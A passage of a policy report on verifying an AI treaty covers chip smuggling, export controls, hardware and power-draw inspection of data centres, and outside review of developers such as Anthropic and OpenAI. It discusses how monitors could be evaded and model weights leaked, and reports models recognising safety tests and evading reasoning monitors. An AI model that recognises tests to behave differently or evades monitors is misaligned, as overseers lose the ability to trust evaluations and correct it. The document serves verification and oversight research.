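Chinese companies have also used banned chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they accessed remotely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Location checks would not have stopped the renting, because the chips were where their owners said they were.

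For years this was generally legal, or at least companies thought so. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the confusion to a 2023 rule against exporting chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China. The rule was unclear about whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, now says it always did. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. As the managerial school would expect, some of the conduct that the rule's drafters wanted to prevent came from its unclear text.

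A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, and it can cover chips already installed. Most exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the chips are for American companies.

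The threshold suits a high training cap much better than a low one. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete the 10²⁶ run, but only 39 days for the 10²⁴ run. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. To stop a company from misusing the exemption, regulators will have to check what the chips are computing, which is a separate and harder problem.

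### Nvidia's position and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, in an interview quoted in Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling does happen. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law, and blamed a supply chain in which chips pass to "our customers’ customers’ customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports.

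Nvidia's position on location checks has changed too. In March 2026 an industry association it belongs to opposed mandatory checks as untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry out such checks, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when asked about his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence and would inspect their sites after delivery. It also said it supported legislation to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis, though in July it had warned that a bill to regulate remote access could have "a material impact on our business".

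The technology had existed for about a year by then, so its availability probably doesn't explain the timing. Huang had resigned for 11 days in November after reports of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Congress was about to question him. Political pressure seems to have brought about the change after Nvidia's commercial interest had failed to.

The Chip Security Act would require such checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

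The act's effect will depend on how the Commerce Department applies it. Infobae reports that the text allows site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves. Sworn statements would make it easy to comply only on paper, since the accused smugglers allegedly already had false documents. The act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect.

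### A test without China's consent

China never agreed to these controls, and selling the banned chips is legal there, so Chinese officials have no duty to look for smuggled chips and some reason to welcome them. If China joined a treaty it wanted to comply with, its customs officers and police could pursue the buyers, and fewer chips would probably be smuggled than under the controls.

The record of the export controls might make hiding chips look harder than it would be for a Chinese government that intended to cheat. Journalists learned about the grey market partly because its sellers had to find customers. A state project would not need to advertise, and it could use chips made in China, which would not appear in American sellers' records. The controls also don't test American compliance, because they don't limit how many chips American companies may own at home or let foreign inspectors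 count them.

The evidence about private intermediaries applies more directly, because a treaty would also depend on companies that make money from selling and renting chips. Charging the accused intermediaries took a long time. The Supermicro defendants were charged about ten months after the shipments that prosecutors describe most fully, and the Earthmade arrest came at least 21 months after the alleged conduct. Investigators may have known about the conduct much earlier, but delays this long would make cheating worthwhile in the illustrative model of AI restraint.

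Smuggling has also made it harder to start a treaty's chip register. China would have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips that it was never supposed to have, and the United States could not tell whether the list was complete. Epoch AI's range spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 45 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese owners might declare their chips more fully if the United States promised not to use the register to prosecute their suppliers.

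## How could an inspector check what known chips are computing?

Even a complete register would show only where the chips are, not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering chatbot questions. An inspector would want to test specific claims, such as "these chips only ran finished models this month", but would have to do so without seeing the company's models, data and code, because neither the company nor its government would hand them over.

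### Declared work and unexplained time

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes two sets of checks. Inspectors first check whether each model and output came from the computation the operator declared, and whether the models have the properties a rule requires. They then check for undeclared uses, on hidden chips or during unexplained time on known ones.

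An inspector has to check both that the operator's records are true and that they account for everything the chips could have done, because an operator could pass either check alone and still break the rules. Suppose a site declares that its chips spend 60 percent of their time running chatbots and 40 percent idle. Every chatbot record could be accurate while a training run fills the supposedly idle time. Or the operator could account for every hour but label the training run as chatbot work.

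Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | What it still needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | the chip keeps a protected log of what it ran | designs that both states trust, and replacement of insecure chips | simple versions are common, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | devices on the cables copy or fingerprint the data passing through | vetted devices and a small trusted computing cluster | parts are on sale, but no complete system has passed a hostile test |
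| Analogue sensors | meters outside the chips record power use, which inspectors compare with the declared work | tamper-proof enclosures, a trusted cluster and good models of expected power use | measurements on single chips, and simulations of whole sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations confidentially | protection from their own government | could start soon |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | access to the right people | could start soon |
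| National intelligence | agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | nothing new | already in use |

Chip security features could eventually give the most precise evidence, but each state would have to trust chips that the other's companies may have designed. Engineers could add some taps and sensors to existing data centres. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

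Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research is much further along. The layers may also not be fully independent. Taps and sensors both need guards to keep the operator from tampering with equipment, and both may rely on the same trusted cluster to analyse the results, so a flaw in that cluster could weaken both.

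The framework covers thousands of chips running for several months. It therefore suits a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP much better than the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴, which about 290 chips could reach in 100 days.

### Checking work by running it again

The most direct way to test a declaration is to repeat some of the work. A check by recomputation would go roughly like this:

1. During normal operation, the operator records the inputs, outputs, model version and settings of each piece of work. It gives the inspector a hash of each record, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.
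2. Later, the inspector picks records at random. The operator can't predict the choice, and can no longer alter a record without creating a mismatch.
3. The operator sends the full records to a facility that both sides guard. Computers there calculate the hashes again and compare them with the originals.
4. The facility reruns the work from the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs.
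5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The inspector receives hashes and a verdict but never the model's parameters. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that the inspector may have secrets too. A test of whether a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass. Both sides can read the facility's software line by line in advance to confirm that it keeps and sends only the hashes and verdict, whereas they could not check what a human inspector remembers.

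The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have already run jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks confidential computing, in which a chip's security features keep data secret during a computation, is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China, so he proposes a neutral data centre under joint supervision. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests that each side could instead supply computers it trusts, and that they cross-check the results.

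A large training run would be too big to repeat in full. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, solve a commercial version of this problem, in which a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model. They divide the computation into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and a few training steps, and record hashes where the blocks meet. A secure area of a processor can then rerun any block without loading the whole model. They assume nobody can break into the secure area, which is reasonable for a cloud customer but less so for a rival state.

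Random sampling reduces the number of records an inspector has to check, by the same arithmetic as in the missile checks under New START. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 samples would give a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1 percent of its records. This holds however many records there are.

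A site with 100,000 H100s provides 10 million chip-days of computing in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 29,000 chip-days, or 0.29 percent of that total. If the operator disguised the run as permitted work, and each record covered the same amount of computing, an inspector who checked about 1,000 random records would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. Unlike a single missile violation, which the missile checks could easily miss, one forbidden training run would leave many false records.

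### Why honest reruns differ

Honest operators would often fail an exact comparison. Chips round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model was asked the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to choose the most likely word every time.

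The proposed check for finished models relies on how they generate text. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by scoring the possible tokens and using random numbers to choose among them. If the inspector reruns the model with the same random numbers, more than 98 percent of tokens match. Where they differ, the check measures how far the operator's token scored below the one the inspector's copy would have chosen. A different model produces larger gaps than rounding does. After 300 tokens, the check almost perfectly distinguished a model from a compressed version of itself. The inspector can process a finished text all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

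Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, check training by comparing gradients, the calculations that determine how each step adjusts the parameters. They first measure how much honest gradients differ across ten chips, then reject any stretch of training that differs by more. This caught every kind of cheating they tried and added 14.3 percent to the computing required. With fixed settings, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest stretches. But they designed the method for companies that outsource fine-tuning, and it doesn't keep data private during a dispute, so a treaty would have to add the guarded facility.

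Even a small error rate matters when inspectors are looking for rare violations. If 0.5 percent of honest samples failed, 3,200 samples would produce about 16 false mismatches, compared with about three real ones from an operator that had falsified 0.1 percent of its records. When Su and colleagues reused their limits with other data, settings and chips, the error rate averaged only 0.055 percent, which would still produce about two false mismatches. Inspectors would need a more exact second test before accusing anyone.

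Such a test may be possible, because software can make results identical to the last digit if the chips, code and grouping of requests stay the same. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software for a large commercial model in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to log many more details, and the inspector would need the same type of chip or an exact simulation of it.

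A zero-knowledge proof is a stricter alternative. It shows that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but the method is currently far too slow. According to Karvonen and colleagues, generating the proofs for a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves the building

Recomputation only tests the records an inspector knows about, and an operator that makes its own hashes could leave out a forbidden run. A network tap creates the hashes independently, from the data on the cables.

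Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed a gateway that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's address label that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so their timing carries no message either. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator stores the contents and must produce them if the inspector asks.

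Neither government would trust a gateway that the other had built, and proving that a processor has no hidden flaws is extremely difficult. The design avoids the need for such proof by letting each side monitor the other's equipment. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre, so both sides receive a copy of the data passing through it. The operator can confirm that the inspector gets only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the gateway has cleaned the packets. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

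The cost of network taps seems manageable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01 percent to its cost, and that taps on the optical links inside would add between 0.2 and 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside. Internal taps are more difficult to engineer, partly because the chips in a rack often communicate over copper wires, and electrical signals are harder to split than light.

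Nobody has built the full gateway yet, and it would have two important gaps. First, recomputation has to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to hide data in ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed checks that greatly reduce this leak and tested them on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. From their results, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still escape. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they would together leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but it shows why exact reruns would be valuable.

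The second gap is that forbidden training could still happen inside the building, because a gateway is only meant to keep the results from getting out. If a secretly trained model did research inside, its owner might need only a few short messages from it. Detecting that would take internal taps or some other measure of what the chips were doing.

### What a power meter can reveal

Power use is an obvious candidate, since every operation takes energy and an inspector can attach a meter outside the operator's equipment. But the energy per operation varies with the type of work, and the meter shows only the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive the most hidden work that a given reading allows. Leaving out a limit set by the chips' speed, it is

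[(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + uncertain overhead energy] / r_hidden,

where r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation could use. The overhead covers such things as cooling and idle power.

Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, each of which might use anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 joules. The declared work could then use as much as 120 joules. If it used only 80, the operator could run 50 hidden operations at 0.8 joules each, and the measured total of 120 joules would still be consistent with the declaration.

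In the worst case, power readings from Nvidia's older A100 chip couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do at full speed on the declared type of work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The 116 percent is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to evade power monitoring could still hide at least 41 percent.

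The limit fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work and measure the energy it used. Even this would be too loose for a low cap. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9 percent equals the output of 5,900 chips, which in 100 days is enough for about twenty runs of 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a fifth of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that checks a whole facility's power supply for this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate.

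They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training, the operator using that disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computation to get an equally good model. These results come entirely from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. Still, the extra computation would reduce the benefit of cheating even when the meter missed it.

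### A detector that only knows permitted work

The best measurements so far on real hardware are in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The forbidden work was training, done either openly or disguised in five general ways, such as mixing it with permitted work or changing its timing.

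Kimpson fitted his detector only to recordings of permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. It examined the current in five-second windows and scored each window on how unusual it looked. He used separate recordings of permitted work to set the score above which the detector would flag a window. When the detector ran continuously, a new window started every second, and an alarm went off if three of five consecutive windows were flagged.

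The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained hidden training. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, into ordinary text generation. The detector caught all 188, although an alarm was already on when 47 began. For the others, the alarm came after a median delay of 3 seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

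The test was small in several ways:

- It used one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more and run on thousands of chips.
- Kimpson didn't test an opponent who studied the detector and adapted to it.
- The chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours, including when the false alarm occurred. The detector watched permitted text generation for less than half an hour, so the true false-alarm rate for that work could be as high as 6.3 an hour.
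- A real company would run many models for many kinds of customers, and the detector would need recordings of all that work.

An operator could also manipulate what gets recorded. If the recordings leave out a type of permitted work, the detector usually raises constant alarms when that work runs, so the inspector knows something is wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may treat training as normal. Kimpson found that a small share of training in the recordings was enough to hide some later training without causing any alarms on permitted work, so an inspector could mistake the lack of alarms for compliance.

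He recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In one exploratory test, when the recordings were short and came from a single day, the detector raised alarms on 29 percent of windows of the same permitted work on other days. Inspectors should also occasionally run known training on the chip to check that the detector still responds. That training has to resemble what a cheat might hide, because a compromised detector could still catch obvious cases.

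### Comparison with two earlier detectors

Two studies earlier in 2026 took the more common approach of showing software labelled examples of both training and permitted work.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) also used a current sensor on one H200, but tested 17 much larger models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The software distinguished training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen. It caught three of four kinds of disguised training at least 99 percent of the time, even when its examples didn't include that kind. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a rule aimed at one feature of training raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

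*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. In 1,404 tests on nine types of chip, the method identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, though accuracy fell to 43 percent for the disguise that was hardest to detect. Using existing readings is much cheaper than installing sensors, but the operator's software could falsify the readings, so the method depends on tamper-proof versions that do not exist yet.

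Kimpson's detection figures look better, but he did not test his detector against the disguise that both earlier detectors handled worst. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on inspectors having foreseen every method of cheating. When he ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published software on his own recordings, one version missed the hardest case of hidden training entirely, and the other classified all the permitted prompt-reading as training.

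The trade-off is that Kimpson's alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared. His detector went off almost continuously during harmless non-AI work that nobody had declared. An operator would therefore have to declare everything, including maintenance and experiments, and any legitimate work it hadn't declared would start an investigation.

### Eleven thousand false alarms an hour

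One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds good for a single chip. At a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own detector, it would mean

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour,

or about three every second. This is a rough figure, since it rests on a single false alarm. At the upper limit for text generation it would be 630,000 an hour. The earlier classifiers have the same problem. Rahman and Tajdari's wrongly flagged about 3 percent of permitted work, so a single check of 100,000 busy chips would produce about 3,000 false results. To get only one false alarm a month from the whole site, each chip could raise one about every 8,200 years.

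Inspectors could deal with this partly by ignoring isolated alarms. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be raising one at any moment. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 290 chips would add nearly 290 more alarms for months, which would be easy to see. This reasoning assumes that false alarms on different chips are unrelated. A software update might change the behaviour of thousands of chips at once, and inspectors would have to find out whether the change was innocent.

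Inspectors could also use alarms to choose which records to recompute. Rerunning ten seconds of work for every false alarm would keep only about 32 chips busy, if reruns took as long as the original work. An automated system could therefore handle the alarms, even though there would be too many for human inspectors. But Kimpson's one false alarm came while the chip was idle, so there was nothing to rerun. In such cases, inspectors would need other evidence, such as internal network taps showing that the chip had exchanged no data.

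### Pilots

Two organisations are trying to combine these methods on larger equipment. One is Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that supplied the instrumented chip Gargiulo and Kulp, and later Kimpson, used. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is now building a pilot that will use network taps and the token comparison of Karvonen and colleagues to recompute work from a rack of H200s.

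The startup Lucid Computing is testing whether a combined system can withstand attack. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the first version, which adds monitoring to two servers with eight H100s each and tests three claims, including where the chips are. The research institute that hosts the servers decides how to attack the system, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. They have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed, which matters because both could benefit if governments adopt the technology.

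Neither pilot appears to have published results yet. Lucid's pilot uses sixteen chips, a number the draft treaty would let anyone own without monitoring, so even a complete success would leave the problems of a large data centre mostly untested. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months, while Harack thinks a robust overall system needs a few years of research, engineering and policy work. A treaty that took effect sooner would have to rely mainly on chip counts, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and could add technical checks as they became ready.

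## Can outsiders check that a developer meets a safety standard?

Checks on chips and cables could at best show which models a data centre ran and how much computing they used. To find out whether those models met a safety standard, someone would also have to test them, judge whether the results were good enough, and confirm that the promised safeguards worked in daily use.

Suppose a standard forbids releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A model fails if testers get dangerous instructions out of it, but if they get none, it may be safe or they may have asked the wrong questions. A model might also correct some of an amateur's mistakes and miss others, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as help. A cap on training compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, leaves much less room for disagreement.

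Developers also release models that have dangerous knowledge, relying on separate AI systems called classifiers to screen requests and block dangerous ones. The developer can modify or switch off a classifier without changing the model. An inspector could compare hashes to confirm that customers were getting the model the testers had examined, but would need records of the whole system to notice a missing classifier.

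### What outside reviewers can see

Much of the public evidence about outside review comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It tests some models before release, tries to break developers' internal monitoring, and reviews the risk reports in which developers argue that the danger from their models is acceptably low.

These reviews initially relied a good deal on trusting the developer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR also relied partly on Anthropic's unpublished answers to a checklist of assurances. It acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

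METR has still been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-automated research. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic invited METR back a few months later, so in this case the reviewer did not lose access after criticizing the company.

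### The November assessment of Anthropic

The next review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR spent about 11 weeks on the company's internal data, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The material included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, staff surveys and internal documents, according to extracts in TheZvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

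METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer with less access might have settled on one of those earlier views.

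METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

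This defence is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could offer the same one, and readers could not tell the difference. The guarded facility proposed for checking computations would also release only a verdict, but both sides would inspect the software in advance. Readers of METR's report, by contrast, have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

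METR's access revealed information that the public could not have learned from Anthropic's own account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and KSL quotes its finding that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR reached that finding by comparing the public report with a private version and other internal data, which no reviewer could have done without the company's consent.

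### Are the safeguards switched on?

Even a thorough review describes a developer at one moment, and a safeguard can fail unnoticed for months afterwards. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company retroactively changed its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk.

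Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap. But it had complete access to its own systems, and an outsider who tested the model once before release would have been much less likely to find the problem. A developer that wanted to save money or please customers could also leave a classifier off and later call it an oversight.

Reviewers can look for such weaknesses by attacking the safeguards. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this to part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Because the exercises were short, they could reveal weaknesses in the monitoring but could not show that it would keep working after the reviewers left.

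Having outside evaluators permanently inside developers would help more. California is considering whether to place evaluators inside frontier developers, and six companies accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord. But permanent access creates a security risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an auditor with access to several developers' secrets would be an attractive target for a rival state.

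### Government testing before release

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a non-profit lacks. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 it had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and later found two security flaws in the released product that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them. The case shows that government testers can find serious problems and that some testing has to continue after release.

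In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling several agencies to set up a voluntary testing protocol for new models. Disputes within the administration about how strict and mandatory the protocol should be had delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order did not give the government power to require a licence.

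OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of the arrangement. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model in late June to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The White House cleared a wider launch after technical testing and talks with the company (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*), and OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). But OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems.

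Anthropic shut down two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview*. Anthropic and the government were still negotiating in late June.

The US government can delay a model, or get a company to withdraw one, within days, and a treaty would depend on that kind of control. But OpenAI and the administration settled the changes to GPT-5.6 between themselves, and nobody else can tell from the phrase "many changes" what was wrong with the model or whether the changes fixed it. China would have no reason to treat a clearance reached this way as evidence that an American model met a shared standard, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese clearance.

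Tests before release also do little about models that a developer keeps for itself, as METR warned in January 2025. A model that speeds up AI research, for example, may be most valuable to its owner if nobody else has it.

### When the model recognises the test

Any test relies on the assumption that the model will behave the same way outside it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. The clues may be ordinary, such as an invented company with very few documents or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave.

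Models' awareness of being tested is a growing problem. In the system card released with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make good test results weaker evidence of safety, though they do not prove that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

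A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 percent of real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, 1,000 independent tests would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance of seeing no harmful act would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

Now suppose it recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. The rate of harmful acts in testing falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance of seeing none rises to

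0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The testers would need about 10,000 tests to be as confident as before. If the model recognised every test, no number would be enough.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test, whereas an AI developer might unintentionally train a model to recognise safety tests. An investigator might therefore find no engineer who intended to cheat and no code written for that purpose. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or look for harmful acts in records of real use. Checking records avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it requires access to customers' private data and finds harm only after it has happened. It also works only if the model has not learned to hide such acts from monitors.

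### What happened when auditors stopped working for the audited

Even when a test is sound, an auditor may have reasons to report a pass. The best evidence on how to change those reasons comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, most of them textile factories. Each plant had to submit a yearly audit and, under the existing system, chose and paid its own auditor.

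That system worked badly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although an honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but independent engineers who measured the same smoke found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance, and many of these were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

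Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half the plants under a different system for two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced return visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. These back-checks typically took place ten days after the audit.
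- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most. They had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. More honest reports might have changed little if the regulator had ignored them.

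Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the changes support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency even with back-checks.

### Could AI audits copy Gujarat?

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and accepting no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. But a reviewer can depend on access as much as on money. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

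Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. However, the worry about access would remain if developers still chose their evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random would address it more directly, because a developer could not reject an evaluator that had criticised it.

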